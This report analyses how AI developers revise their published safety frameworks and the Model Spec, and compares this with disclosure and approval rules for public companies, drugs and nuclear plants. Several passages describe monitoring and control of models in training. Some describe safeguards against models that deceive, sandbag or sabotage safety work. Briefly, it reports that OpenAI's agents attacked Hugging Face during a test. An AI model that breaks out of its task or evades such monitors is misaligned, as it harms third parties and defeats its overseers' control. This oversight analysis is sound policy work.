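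The new text has five main chapters, each named after a value: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Infobae, OpenAI says that these values were already in the document and that the new arrangement explains why the model should act as it does. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that the blog post also announced changes to some defaults and new guidance on context, oversight and agency. The red-line principles, such as the one against helping to create weapons of mass destruction, stayed the same.

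Three of the changes show how detailed each kind of notice was. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* includes the release note, and Infobae and Mowshowitz report the changelog's contents.

| Subject | Text of 18 August | Text of 29 October | Changelog | Release note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects of the model's actions | Root level: no user or developer can override the rule | User level: users and developers can explicitly override it | Gives the new level and mentions clearer guidance on authorization and trade-offs | Mentions revised guidance, but not the level |
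| Loving humanity and being curious | Sections of their own | Removed as sections | Most detailed style guidance retired | Most detailed style guidance retired |
| Human oversight and shutdown | A rule against aiming to avoid shutdown, but no separate section | A separate root-level principle | Explicit guidance added | Guidance on oversight added |

#### The rule on side effects

OpenAI added the rule "Control and communicate side effects" in September 2025, when its models were beginning to act as agents. An agent told to free up disk space, for example, might delete files the user still needs. Under the rule, the model should minimize and disclose irreversible actions and prefer ones it can undo.

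thezvi quotes this line from the changelog: "Makes 'Control and communicate side effects' a user-level principle." Infobae's account of the changelog adds that the change came with clearer guidance on authorization and trade-offs. The line is accurate about the new level. 日本時事新聞, which compared the two versions, also found the rule at root level in August and at user level in October. But the quoted words leave out the old level, so a reader who has not seen the August text cannot tell from them whether OpenAI promoted or demoted the rule.

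The importance of the demotion is debatable. Mowshowitz regretted it, but he reported an assessment from Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that it changed nothing functionally because users could already authorize side effects. The new wording still requires "explicit and specific" permission before the model burdens the user much more than the request implies, or harms other people beyond what social norms allow.

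However, OpenAI has loosened the side-effects rule somewhat, at least as written, by moving it from root level to user level. Nobody in a conversation can waive a root-level rule, which protects people outside the conversation. Now someone in the conversation can permit side effects that fall on others, subject to the Spec's other rules against harm. Under the October 2025 version, the model also had to default to inaction when two root-level principles conflicted. If that instruction still applies, it no longer covers conflicts between the side-effects rule and a root-level principle.

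The quoted line, Infobae's account of the changelog and the release note give no reason for the demotion. A likely reason is OpenAI's general policy of reserving the root level for rules it considers necessary for everyone and putting as many others as possible at lower levels, to avoid being paternalistic. The EU code's standard for framework changelogs would have required OpenAI to give its reason.

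The same revision also added a stricter rule at root level. Unless explicitly told otherwise, the model must treat side effects as real even if the task appears to be a simulation, a training exercise or a test. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's reason is that safety tests give accurate results only if a model behaves the same way in training, testing and use. The rule is clearly relevant to the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test. The release note's phrase about revised guidance on side effects covers both this addition, which tightens the rules, and the demotion, which loosens them.

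#### Love of humanity and curiosity as style

The August version had a chapter called "Use appropriate style". It included sections with instructions for the model to love humanity and be warm, and others on formatting text and keeping spoken answers short. OpenAI dropped the chapter in October.

According to Infobae, OpenAI's reason is that the form of an answer should suit each user's language, culture and preferences, and that the user's own feedback is the best evidence of these. This is a good reason to stop prescribing a format, but it has little to do with Mowshowitz's objection that loving humanity "is not a 'style' to then retire". He would have ranked it higher.

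OpenAI's own system of levels supports Mowshowitz, though OpenAI can reply that the label matches the document because it had filed "Love humanity" under style. OpenAI typically treats tone and style as guidelines and puts truthfulness at the user level, which is stronger. According to Mowshowitz, the sections on loving humanity and being curious were both at user level, the same level as truthfulness.

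The new chapter on care may keep some of the deleted content in different words. It tells the model to consider everyone its work affects, including people who appear in a task or rely on the result. This is more concrete than an instruction to love humanity, and arguably more useful. A changelog entry naming the deleted sections and their replacement would have let readers judge the change themselves.

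#### Edits that are easy to miss

Mowshowitz also found that OpenAI had changed its description of the purpose of root-level rules. In his reading, the new text puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and protecting the chain of command, and more on private information and breaking the law. The October 2025 version already mentioned violations of law, so the clearer shift is towards privacy. Infobae's account of the changelog mentions an updated chain of command but not this change of emphasis. The changelog lists only "notable updates", so OpenAI decides what is notable, much as California lets a developer decide first what is material.

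The changelog disclosed that OpenAI had changed the rule on side effects and removed most of the style guidance. As Infobae and Mowshowitz relay it, however, the changelog did not make clear that the rule had been demoted or that the removed text covered more than style. Both facts came out because OpenAI keeps old versions online and a few people compared them. Mowshowitz considers the old and new Specs similar in philosophy and in practice, so there is little reason to suspect OpenAI of hiding a major reversal. After the revision, OpenAI invited comments on the new values and trade-offs.

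### When the text and the model differ

A specification can change without any immediate effect on the models. CNA reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's current models did not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that the company was exploring new training methods to teach them its principles. A reader who learned of the side-effects change on 29 October therefore could not conclude that ChatGPT had become less careful that day.

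OpenAI sometimes changes the Spec to match what a model already does. When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, it changes one or the other so that they match. Its release notes for October 2025 suggest that the model changed first in that case too. OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October to recognize signs of distress better, then extended the Spec's section on self-harm on 27 October to cover signs of delusion and mania. An edit may therefore describe either planned or existing behaviour, and the changelog rarely shows which.

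OpenAI also defines good behaviour partly outside the published text. It says the public version is fully consistent with its intentions but may omit some details, and that more detailed policies can also supply rules. Outsiders have to take the consistency on trust. Even a model trained on the right text may give correct answers in training for reasons that fail in new situations.

Tests can narrow this gap. OpenAI's evaluations give a model scenarios for each part of the Spec, and a second model grades the responses. According to OpenAI, the graders should in theory need only the Spec, but they were more accurate with a short note on what counts as compliance in each scenario. If OpenAI's own grading models need such notes, other readers may also disagree about what a rule requires. Comparisons over time are harder to interpret because OpenAI tests older models against newer rules, which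 it says accounts for a small part of the improvement it has measured.

Behaviour can also change while the text stays the same. OpenAI did not revise the Model Spec between 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026. During those eight months, OpenAI recorded these changes, among others:

- In January it updated GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to make its personality more conversational.
- In February it made the same model's tone more measured.
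- In March it released GPT-5.3 Instant, which gave fewer caveats, and then cut teasers such as "You'll never believe" from its answers.
- In May it made GPT-5.5 Instant's answers easier to read and less prone to excessive length.

Someone who followed only the Spec would have missed all of these changes. OpenAI announced them elsewhere, but its notices are sometimes late. On 10 January 2026 it shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem in two of its settings, because users preferred faster answers. It also reduced the time for the "Extended" setting by mistake. Both changes first appear in the release notes in an entry dated 4 February, the day OpenAI corrected the error.

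Users may also get different behaviour under the same specification. On the day it published the October revision, OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering for people on its free and cheapest paid plans. The main GPT-6 model on two more expensive plans did not change, according to Releasebot's copy of the notice.

These examples mostly concern tone and speed, so they posed little risk. But a developer can use the same methods (a new system prompt or another round of training) to make a model refuse fewer dangerous requests without editing a published rule. Under the EU code, the AI Office would receive the system prompt, though possibly not until the next update to the Model Report. The effects of retraining would be harder to detect, because officials would have to test the model before and after the retraining.

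## What past framework revisions show

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all revised their safety frameworks since the start of 2025. Journalists and researchers usually noticed the important changes within days, because the companies had published the new texts. But there is no sign that criticism led any developer to restore a rule it had loosened. These cases are few and well known, so they cannot show how often frameworks get weaker.

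### OpenAI, April 2025: persuasion and rival releases

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting autonomously. OpenAI rated each model from low to critical on all four, and it could not release a model that still rated high after safeguards. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi quotes the old definition of Critical for persuasion, which a model met if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest.

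OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 15 April 2025 tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, but no longer covers persuasion. Under the earlier version, a bad enough test result for persuasion could stop a release. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion risk through the Model Spec, limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. As OpenAI describes them, none of these measures sets a level of persuasive ability at which the company would withhold a model.

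OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological risks and long-range autonomy (a model's ability to work independently for long periods) into new "research categories", for which it was still developing tests.

The other contentious change was the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements after a rival releases a poorly protected model. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival, but it could keep that promise with weak safeguards if the rival has none. The main protection is then OpenAI's own judgment that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Outsiders could check only whether OpenAI had acknowledged the adjustment.

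OpenAI published the text and a summary of its reasons on the same day. The company would now track only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". According to the explanation that thezvi quotes, persuasion did not meet these criteria, but the blog post did not identify which of the five it failed. The last may be the most likely, since a model that gradually shifted the opinions of millions of people might do great harm that was neither instantaneous nor clearly irreversible.

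The press covered the revision within a day. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of both changes. It also noted that OpenAI was not alone, since some members of the European Parliament were worried that the latest draft of the EU code had made testing for disinformation risks voluntary. It added that persuasive ability is not necessarily dangerous, because researchers at Cornell and MIT had found that conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

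Specialists who compared the two versions reached mixed conclusions. thezvi found the argument for dropping persuasion "entirely unpersuasive" and reported that OpenAI's own o3 model had recommended restoring it at least as a research category. AI Lab Watch, despite its complaint about vague safeguards, welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company, since the old framework had only one sentence on alignment.

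The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, whom the article describes as chief of preparedness, said that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". The published documents do not show whether the shorter reviews prompted the revision or resulted from better automated tests.

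OpenAI brought persuasion back in May 2026, in the separate Frontier Governance Framework rather than the Preparedness Framework. The new document lists harmful manipulation among its four risks, as the EU code requires. It describes three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and it does not restore the old persuasion threshold. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The document is only a public summary of the framework OpenAI keeps for the AI Office, so the full version may contain tiers for manipulation.

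### Anthropic, May 2025: a security rule narrowed before a launch

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It was the first model to which the company applied its "AI Safety Level 3" rules, a stricter set of protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. A new version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which narrowed the rules on theft, had taken effect on 14 May.

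The previous version of Anthropic's safety framework required the company to protect model weights against most attackers, including its own employees. The new version still covers employees who have no access to the systems that process the weights, but it excludes "sophisticated" insiders, defined as employees who have such access or can request it. These employees are also the best placed to steal a model. Anthropic recorded the change in its changelog.

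There is a reasonable technical case for the exclusion. Stopping a determined engineer who works with the weights is much harder than keeping out everyone else, and the necessary controls could slow much ordinary research. A company may also discover such a problem only when it first has to apply the rule.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, noticed the change and objected soon after the launch. He welcomed the new protections but argued that a company should not quietly weaken its requirements at the last minute so that it can meet them. The changelog shows that the change came just before the launch, but this timing is consistent with both his explanation and the innocent one. An account of which parts of the old standard Anthropic could not yet meet on 14 May would have been better evidence.

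The launch went ahead, and the narrower rule stayed in force until the rewrite of February 2026. Neither California's law nor the EU code existed yet, but if they had, one deadline would have fallen after the launch and the other before it. Under California's 30-day limit, Anthropic could have waited until 13 June to publish the change, three weeks after the launch. Under the EU code, the AI Office would have received the new text by 21 May, the day before the launch.

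### Anthropic, February 2026: the pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced the general commitment to pause with narrower promises. Outsiders easily found this change because Anthropic explained it openly the same day and GovAI and others analysed it. Anthropic gave better notice than California law requires.

Readers cannot easily test Anthropic's argument about less careful competitors, because it concerns what other companies would do if Anthropic paused. Later, in August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training and put its largest planned training run on hold. This shows that a leading competitor will sometimes slow down even when that requires a considerable sacrifice. It does not refute Anthropic's argument, because OpenAI was responding to an attack by its own models and to signs of dangerous capabilities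 in Astra, and the pause was short.

Criticism produced one quick correction, the clearer threshold for AI progress in version 3.1. But Anthropic did not restore its general commitment to pause, and the July 2026 version still contains the narrower promises. Clarifying the threshold required little of Anthropic and made its policy easier to apply, while restoring the commitment could have forced it to stop work while its rivals continued.

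The revision came about eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The law's duty to publish and justify changes may not have applied to this document, but if it did, it did not prevent the revision.

### Google DeepMind, September 2025 and April 2026

Google DeepMind's recent revisions added rules to its safety framework. In September 2025, it introduced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. Its latest revision, in April 2026, added a new kind of capability level alongside the critical ones. The company disclosed both changes on its website.

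The addition of manipulation came five months after OpenAI had moved persuasion out of its framework. Companies commonly explain revisions as the result of learning, but the state of knowledge alone did not determine what these two leading developers wrote, since they moved in opposite directions on the same risk. Each may have had sound reasons, but their decisions also depended on judgments about which risks belong in a framework. A justification for a revision should set out those judgments as well as the evidence.

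Additions need less scrutiny than deletions, but readers still have to compare the full texts to check that a revision presented as an addition removed nothing.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: a disputed rule that OpenAI did not amend

A developer can also avoid revising its framework by reading the existing text more narrowly. OpenAI faced such an accusation in February 2026, after it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework.

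According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards at this rating against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. If so, OpenAI may have broken the part of SB 53 that requires a developer to follow its own framework.

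OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law and that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex, it had tried to clarify that the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A spokesperson said that the model had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

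This reply did not settle the dispute, because OpenAI also said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's April 2025 revision had also placed long-range autonomy among the research categories, for which the company was still developing advanced tests. Under OpenAI's interpretation, then, an important safeguard depended on an ability the company could not yet measure reliably.

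Nolan also quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who read the documents and thought the rule "doesn't look ambiguous". Calvin objected that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company may write whatever plan it chooses and change it as needed, as long as it does not violate the plan or lie about it.

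OpenAI could have amended the sentence before the release, and California law would have allowed it up to 30 days to publish the change and the reasons for it. But an amendment limiting the safeguards to autonomous models would have looked like loosening the rule for a particular product. Presenting the limit as a clarification let OpenAI maintain that the rule had never changed. No amendment was needed if OpenAI's reading was right, but if the critics' reading was right, OpenAI in effect used the safety report to announce a change to the framework while calling it a clarification.

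The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI transparency, but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. That answer was routine and did not indicate what the office thought of the complaint.

Three months later, in May 2026, OpenAI designated its new Frontier Governance Framework, rather than the Preparedness Framework, as its "Frontier AI Framework" under California law. The new document does not contain the disputed rule or the clause on rival releases. If the designation holds, a similar complaint about the Preparedness Framework would be harder to bring as a breach of the duty to comply, though the ban on misleading statements would still apply. There is no evidence that the dispute prompted the new document. OpenAI needed one anyway to explain how it complies with the EU code, and the Commission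 would soon be able to impose fines.

The designation is also open to challenge. OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details on how it decides on releases. The Attorney General could cite both to argue that at least part of the Preparedness Framework belongs to the legal framework.

The new document has its own amendment procedure. Senior staff may propose updates, the legal department oversees the process, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives material updates "for oversight". OpenAI promises a changelog and a justification for each material update within 30 days, the longest delay California allows. The procedure does not cover changes to the Preparedness Framework.

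### OpenAI since August 2026: new practices under an old framework

When OpenAI announced stricter safeguards on 18 August 2026, it also said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described this as a rewrite of a document that no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. No replacement had appeared by mid-November and the April 2025 version was still in use, but OpenAI's practices had already changed considerably.

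The new monitoring is the clearest example. OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on its most advanced reinforcement learning runs (training that rewards a model for good results), and it did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. Constantin reports that nobody was monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

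Under the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) that it generates. Automated investigators then examine suspicious cases, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system finds something concerning. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the responsible teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

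OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests involving tools, for models at least as capable as its model Sol. Since 7 August, it has also required monitoring for every other use of Astra with tools. These rules are far more specific than the 2025 framework's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI announced all of them in a blog post, so a reader comparing versions of the framework would have found no change.

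OpenAI made further announcements but left the framework unchanged. *Path to Astra* applied the 2025 thresholds on 1 September and designated Astra the first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* then argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. A safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is a full argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and published some initial guidelines.

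| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced | What it did with the framework |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities | Applied the 2025 thresholds |
| 18 August | Stricter isolation and monitoring during training | Promised to revise the framework |
| 1 September | Astra met the Critical threshold | Applied the 2025 thresholds |
| 28 September | Early guidelines for safety cases | Said it was working on "a framework to codify these practices" |
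| 5 November | A specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, was also Critical | Continued to use its existing ratings |
| 18 November | An overview of safeguards from research to release | Described them in another blog post |

The November entries come from CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The phrase about codifying practices does not make clear whether the guidelines will become part of the Preparedness Framework or a separate document.

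Outsiders had little reason to object to the order of events in August. The changes made the rules stricter, and few people would want a company to finish redrafting a policy before it started monitoring dangerous training runs. OpenAI also admitted a serious error.

The risk is that OpenAI could later reduce the monitoring without editing the framework, for example if it decided next year that the monitoring used too much computing power. It describes the paging procedure as its "current implementation" and expects its guidelines on safety cases to evolve. The Seoul commitments would require it to explain the reduction publicly, but nobody enforces them. Including the monitoring in the revised framework would at least make a later reduction visible to anyone who compared versions. It is doubtful whether California's duty to publish and justify changes would apply as long as OpenAI treats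 the Frontier Governance Framework as its only legal framework.

Staffing changes can also matter. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The framework's text would have stayed the same either way, but the quality of the tests it prescribes depends heavily on who runs them.

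### Trackers and the lack of systematic studies

No published study appears to have coded each revision in a full set of frameworks as stronger or weaker, measured the delay between each change and its announcement, and counted unannounced edits. The available evidence consists of case comparisons by specialists and a few indexes and trackers designed for other purposes.

METR has done the broadest comparative work, but its comparison of company policies does not rate successive versions of the same policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists published policies with the dates companies issued and last updated them. In November 2025 it listed eleven policies but still gave OpenAI's under the title of the 2023 version, seven months after OpenAI had replaced it. Such an index helps people find policies but cannot serve as a record of how they changed.

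ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) comes closer to systematic coding. This online tracker detects edits to companies' web pages and rates each by severity and by whether it is good or bad for users. On 19 August 2026 it detected that OpenAI had reorganised a page on its safety standards, adding three sentences and modifying four. The page now featured the previous day's post on the new safeguards instead of the Preparedness Framework of April 2025. ConductAtlas rated the edit low in severity and neutral for users.

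That rating is reasonable for a change to a list of links, and the framework itself stayed in force. But it shows the limits of such a tool, which recorded a minor edit to a web page when OpenAI had just announced some of the largest changes to its safety practices in years. ConductAtlas also logged an update to the page that announces the Frontier Governance Framework, where one featured article had replaced another. The framework is a separate PDF, so comparing versions of the web page would not detect a change to the framework's text.

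A proper study would need every old version of each document and the date the company adopted each change, and California law guarantees neither. Classifying the changes as looser or stricter would also be contentious. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, added the clause on rival releases, introduced separate reports on safeguards and paid more attention to misaligned models. Counting these edits would suggest a balance between looser and stricter changes, but someone mainly worried about election interference would weigh them differently from someone mainly worried about models escaping control.

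Researchers could reduce that problem by coding individual promises instead of whole revisions. Two coders who did not know which version was newer could separately judge which version of a clause commits the company to more. A low rate of agreement would mean that "weakened" is often a matter of opinion. The researchers could then check whether each weaker clause appears in the changelog. They would still miss cases like GPT-5.3-Codex, where the dispute was over the meaning of an unchanged sentence.

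Whether a change makes a framework stricter or looser is also weak evidence of the company's motive. After OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, Fortune (2026) cited an expert who thought the request might partly aim to prevent a catastrophe but could also protect the company's lead by hindering competitors. A company may likewise adopt a strict rule that it already meets and its rivals do not.

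### Detection, correction and the changes nobody sees

Publication made changes easier to detect. thezvi could judge OpenAI's case for dropping persuasion from its framework because he had both versions, and the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaching the framework only because it was public. Without the published texts, any such dispute would have stayed inside the company.

Corrections were rarer, and most had causes other than public criticism. OpenAI brought manipulation back into its public documents in a text written to satisfy EU rules, and it tightened its monitoring after its models attacked another company. Anthropic fixed its ambiguous threshold in response to readers, but its revised promises on pausing and its narrower rule on insiders remained in force for months despite criticism. Public objections may still have influenced these companies in ways that outsiders cannot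 see, for instance by making them more careful with the next draft, but these cases provide no way to separate such an effect from other influences.

The companies would answer that reversal is the wrong test, because many revisions reflect what they have learned. OpenAI attributed its 2025 changes to its own testing, outside experts and "lessons from the field", and calls the framework a "living document". This defence has real support, since even AI Lab Watch, a severe critic, considered the 2025 version an improvement. OpenAI also learned from the attack on Hugging Face that it had monitored too little, and it acted on that. A company that never revised its framework would be ignoring such evidence.

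But the defence is stronger for some changes than for others. When OpenAI extended its monitoring, it could point to a specific event and mistake. When it removed persuasion from its framework, its published explanation relied on new criteria for what the framework should cover, and cited no finding that models had become less persuasive or that persuasion did less harm. Anthropic's argument for dropping its general pledge to pause was mainly about competitors' behaviour. These reasons may be sound, but they are choices about priorities and strategy, and calling them lessons makes them sound more like findings than they are. A useful justification would explain what the company has learned since it wrote the old rule.

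The public record includes only revisions that companies were willing to defend in public, and not the weakenings that a duty of notice prevented, so it probably understates any deterrent effect. It also omits changes that companies made through private interpretation or in confidential documents, which would make the companies' record look better than it is. Comparing revisions before and after SB 53 took effect would not yet help much, because there are so few cases and because models, competition and European rules are all changing at the same time. Internal drafts and board minutes would be better evidence, but outsiders are likely to see them only through a whistleblower, a lawsuit or an investigation.

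## When other regulated fields require notice and when they require permission

AI safety frameworks have existed only since 2023, so their record of revisions is short. Public companies, drug manufacturers and nuclear plants have followed rules for changing their own documents and practices for much longer. The rules on company codes of ethics and corporate governance rely on disclosure. The US rules on drugs and nuclear plants also require permission for changes that could reduce safety, but let companies make most other changes without it.

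### Codes of ethics: notice within four business days

In 1999 the board of the energy company Enron exempted the chief financial officer from the code of conduct so that he could run partnerships that did business with Enron. After Enron collapsed, Congress required public companies to disclose such exemptions promptly.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, requires companies to disclose changes to the code of ethics for their chief executive and senior finance and accounting officers. The requirement is in Item 5.05 of Form 8-K, the form on which companies report important events between their regular reports. A company that amends the code must describe the change and give the date. If it waives a rule for one of these officers, it must also name the officer. SEC's *Form 8-K* sets a general deadline of four business days after the event.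 A company may post the disclosure on its website instead of filing the form, and an SEC correction applied the same deadline to website disclosures.

The SEC does not approve the change, and the company does not have to give a reason. New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq rules require the board to approve any waiver for an executive officer, though the New York Stock Exchange also accepts approval by a board committee. Enron's exemption would have met this requirement, because its board had approved it.

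The company can leave out amendments that are technical, administrative or otherwise non-substantive. It makes that judgment first, so as in California, much depends on its own view of what matters. Item 5.05 also covers some departures from the code that leave its text unchanged. A waiver includes an "implicit waiver", which occurs when an executive officer learns of a material departure from the code and the company fails to act within a reasonable time. A similar rule for safety frameworks would require a developer to report that it had knowingly released a model without a promised safeguard. It would not settle a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI denied that it had departed from its framework.

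Later checks are weak because the SEC can punish a company for a missing report but usually needs a whistleblower or a scandal to learn that there was something to report. Companies can also write their codes so that they don't need waivers. If the code allows a conflict of interest once a committee has approved it, the approved conflict doesn't depart from the code, and the company has nothing to disclose.

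There is little research on these disclosures. *A thematic analysis of code of ethics disclosures* (Cullinan, Holowczak and colleagues) examined every Item 5.05 filing from 2004 to 2020, whereas earlier studies had used fewer than 50 observations. Filings include only what companies chose to report, and they cannot show how many waivers went unreported or whether the duty to disclose made executives behave better.

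### Comply or explain: the UK evidence

Corporate governance codes in the UK and several other countries let a company depart from a rule if it publicly explains why. In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council maintains the code. Each listed company decides whether its arrangements comply, and its annual report must identify any departures and give reasons for shareholders to judge.

Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, studied how this worked from December 1998 to June 2004. They read the annual reports of 245 non-financial companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large companies on the London Stock Exchange. For each year, they recorded whether a company followed each of eight provisions, such as having an audit committee of outside directors. This gave them 10,288 observations.

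They also sorted the companies' explanations into "specific" and "general". A specific explanation had to contain verifiable facts about the company's circumstances. BBA, for example, said it had not named a senior independent director because three outside directors had joined within the past year and the board needed time to settle. Reuters said only that it considered such an appointment unnecessary at present, which counted as general. The researchers did not judge whether a specific reason was a good one, so their count of useful explanations is, if anything, too high.

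Average compliance with a provision rose from 76.7 percent to 91.4 percent over the period. The biggest increases came in two areas where the code was new or stricter than its predecessor. Compliance with the one-year limit on directors' contracts rose from 35 to 80 percent, and the share of companies with a senior independent director rose from 57 to 92 percent. This is reasonable evidence, though not proof, that a public standard with a duty to explain can change what companies do. Every company in the sample was subject to the code, so there was no comparison group, and the Enron and WorldCom scandals put pressure on boards in the same years.

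The explanations were much less impressive. Companies gave none for 17 percent of their departures from the code, although the code required one. Roughly six in ten departures had an unconvincing explanation, and two in ten had a specific one.

The closest parallel to a developer loosening its framework is a company that stopped following a provision. Most of these companies gave no explanation. Arcot and colleagues found only one company in the whole sample that gave a specific, verifiable reason for a departure that was not temporary. Companies that did not comply at the start tended to repeat the same explanation each year until they complied.

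Shareholders seem to have paid little attention to the reasons companies gave for not complying. Companies that complied, or gave specific reasons for not complying, returned about 5 percent a year more to investors than companies that gave general explanations or none. Adjusting for company size and the ratio of book value to market value widened the gap to more than 12 percent. The researchers concluded that a poor explanation could help investors spot a badly run company, but that few investors used it that way. They did not adjust for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising, which may account for part of the gap.

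Shareholders can be slow to react to poor explanations. The supermarket chain Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions for years, with poor explanations or none. Shareholders apparently did not object until 2004, when the company issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history. It appointed its first outside director the following March. Investors can still replace the board after bad results, but if the public reads a developer's justification only after a catastrophe, it is too late to prevent the harm.

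The published version of the study, *Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010), again reported frequent standard explanations and problems with monitoring and enforcement. Compliance stayed high. *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'* (Hinks, 2015) reported that 94 percent of companies followed all of the code's provisions, or all but one or two, in 2014, and that the FRC planned to examine the explanations of those that did not. More recently, *From principles to prosperity*, an opinion piece from the Institute of Directors, argued that companies now avoid departing from the code because they fear criticism, while index funds own shares in too many companies to discuss the reasons for departures. If so, the duty to explain mainly pressures companies to comply.

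That pressure depends on somebody else writing the rule. A company cannot edit the UK code, so it must explain a departure from a provision every year until the departure ends. An AI developer can rewrite its own framework, so it explains the change once and then complies fully with the new rule.

### Drug manufacturing: four procedures for different levels of risk

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug together with many of the conditions for making it, including the formula, the production process and the quality tests. 21 CFR 314.70, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (new drug application), covers changes to those conditions.

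A drug company must notify the FDA of each change beyond the variations its approval allows. FDA's *Supplements and Other Changes to an Approved Application* (2004) also requires the company to assess how a manufacturing change affects the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity and potency. The procedure depends on how likely the change is to cause harm.

| Potential for an adverse effect | When the company may sell the changed drug | Example |
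|---|---|---|
| Substantial | After the FDA approves the change | Loosening a quality limit on the company's own initiative |
| Moderate | 30 days after the FDA receives notice, unless it objects | Dropping a test because the official drug standard no longer includes it |
| Moderate, for certain listed changes | As soon as the FDA receives notice | Adding a test, or strengthening a warning on the label |
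| Minimal | At once, with a description in the next annual report | Removing an ingredient that only adds colour |

A company can add a quality test as soon as the FDA receives notice, but it generally needs the agency's approval to remove one. If an official standard has already dropped the test, the company only has to give notice and wait 30 days, because outside experts have judged the test unnecessary.

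A company could also try to hide a risky change among harmless ones. FDA guidance addresses this by recommending that companies file a set of related changes under the strictest category that applies to any of them. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which contained many kinds of edits, would be hard to handle without a similar rule.

The manufacturer first chooses the category for a change, but the FDA can reply during the 30-day wait that the change needs approval. If the FDA later rejects a change that the manufacturer made after giving notice, it can order the manufacturer to stop distributing the affected drug. FDA inspectors can also examine the manufacturer's records.

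If a company wrongly classifies a change as minimal, patients may take the altered drug for months before anyone at the FDA reads about it. If it wrongly puts a useful improvement in the strictest category, patients have to wait for it while the agency reviews the file.

### Nuclear plants: changes without prior approval

A US nuclear plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which reviews a safety analysis report submitted by the operator. The report describes the plant's equipment, its procedures and the accidents it must withstand. 10 CFR 50.59 (eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*) governs later changes to what the report describes.

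The operator may make a change without permission unless it would alter the technical specifications in the licence or meet any of eight criteria. Four of them concern a "more than minimal increase" in how often an accident or equipment malfunction would happen, or in how bad it would be. The other four cover changes that:

- could cause a type of accident the report has not analysed;
- could make a malfunction turn out differently than the report predicts;
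- would exceed or alter a design limit on the barriers that contain radioactive material;
- would depart from the calculation methods behind the safety analysis.

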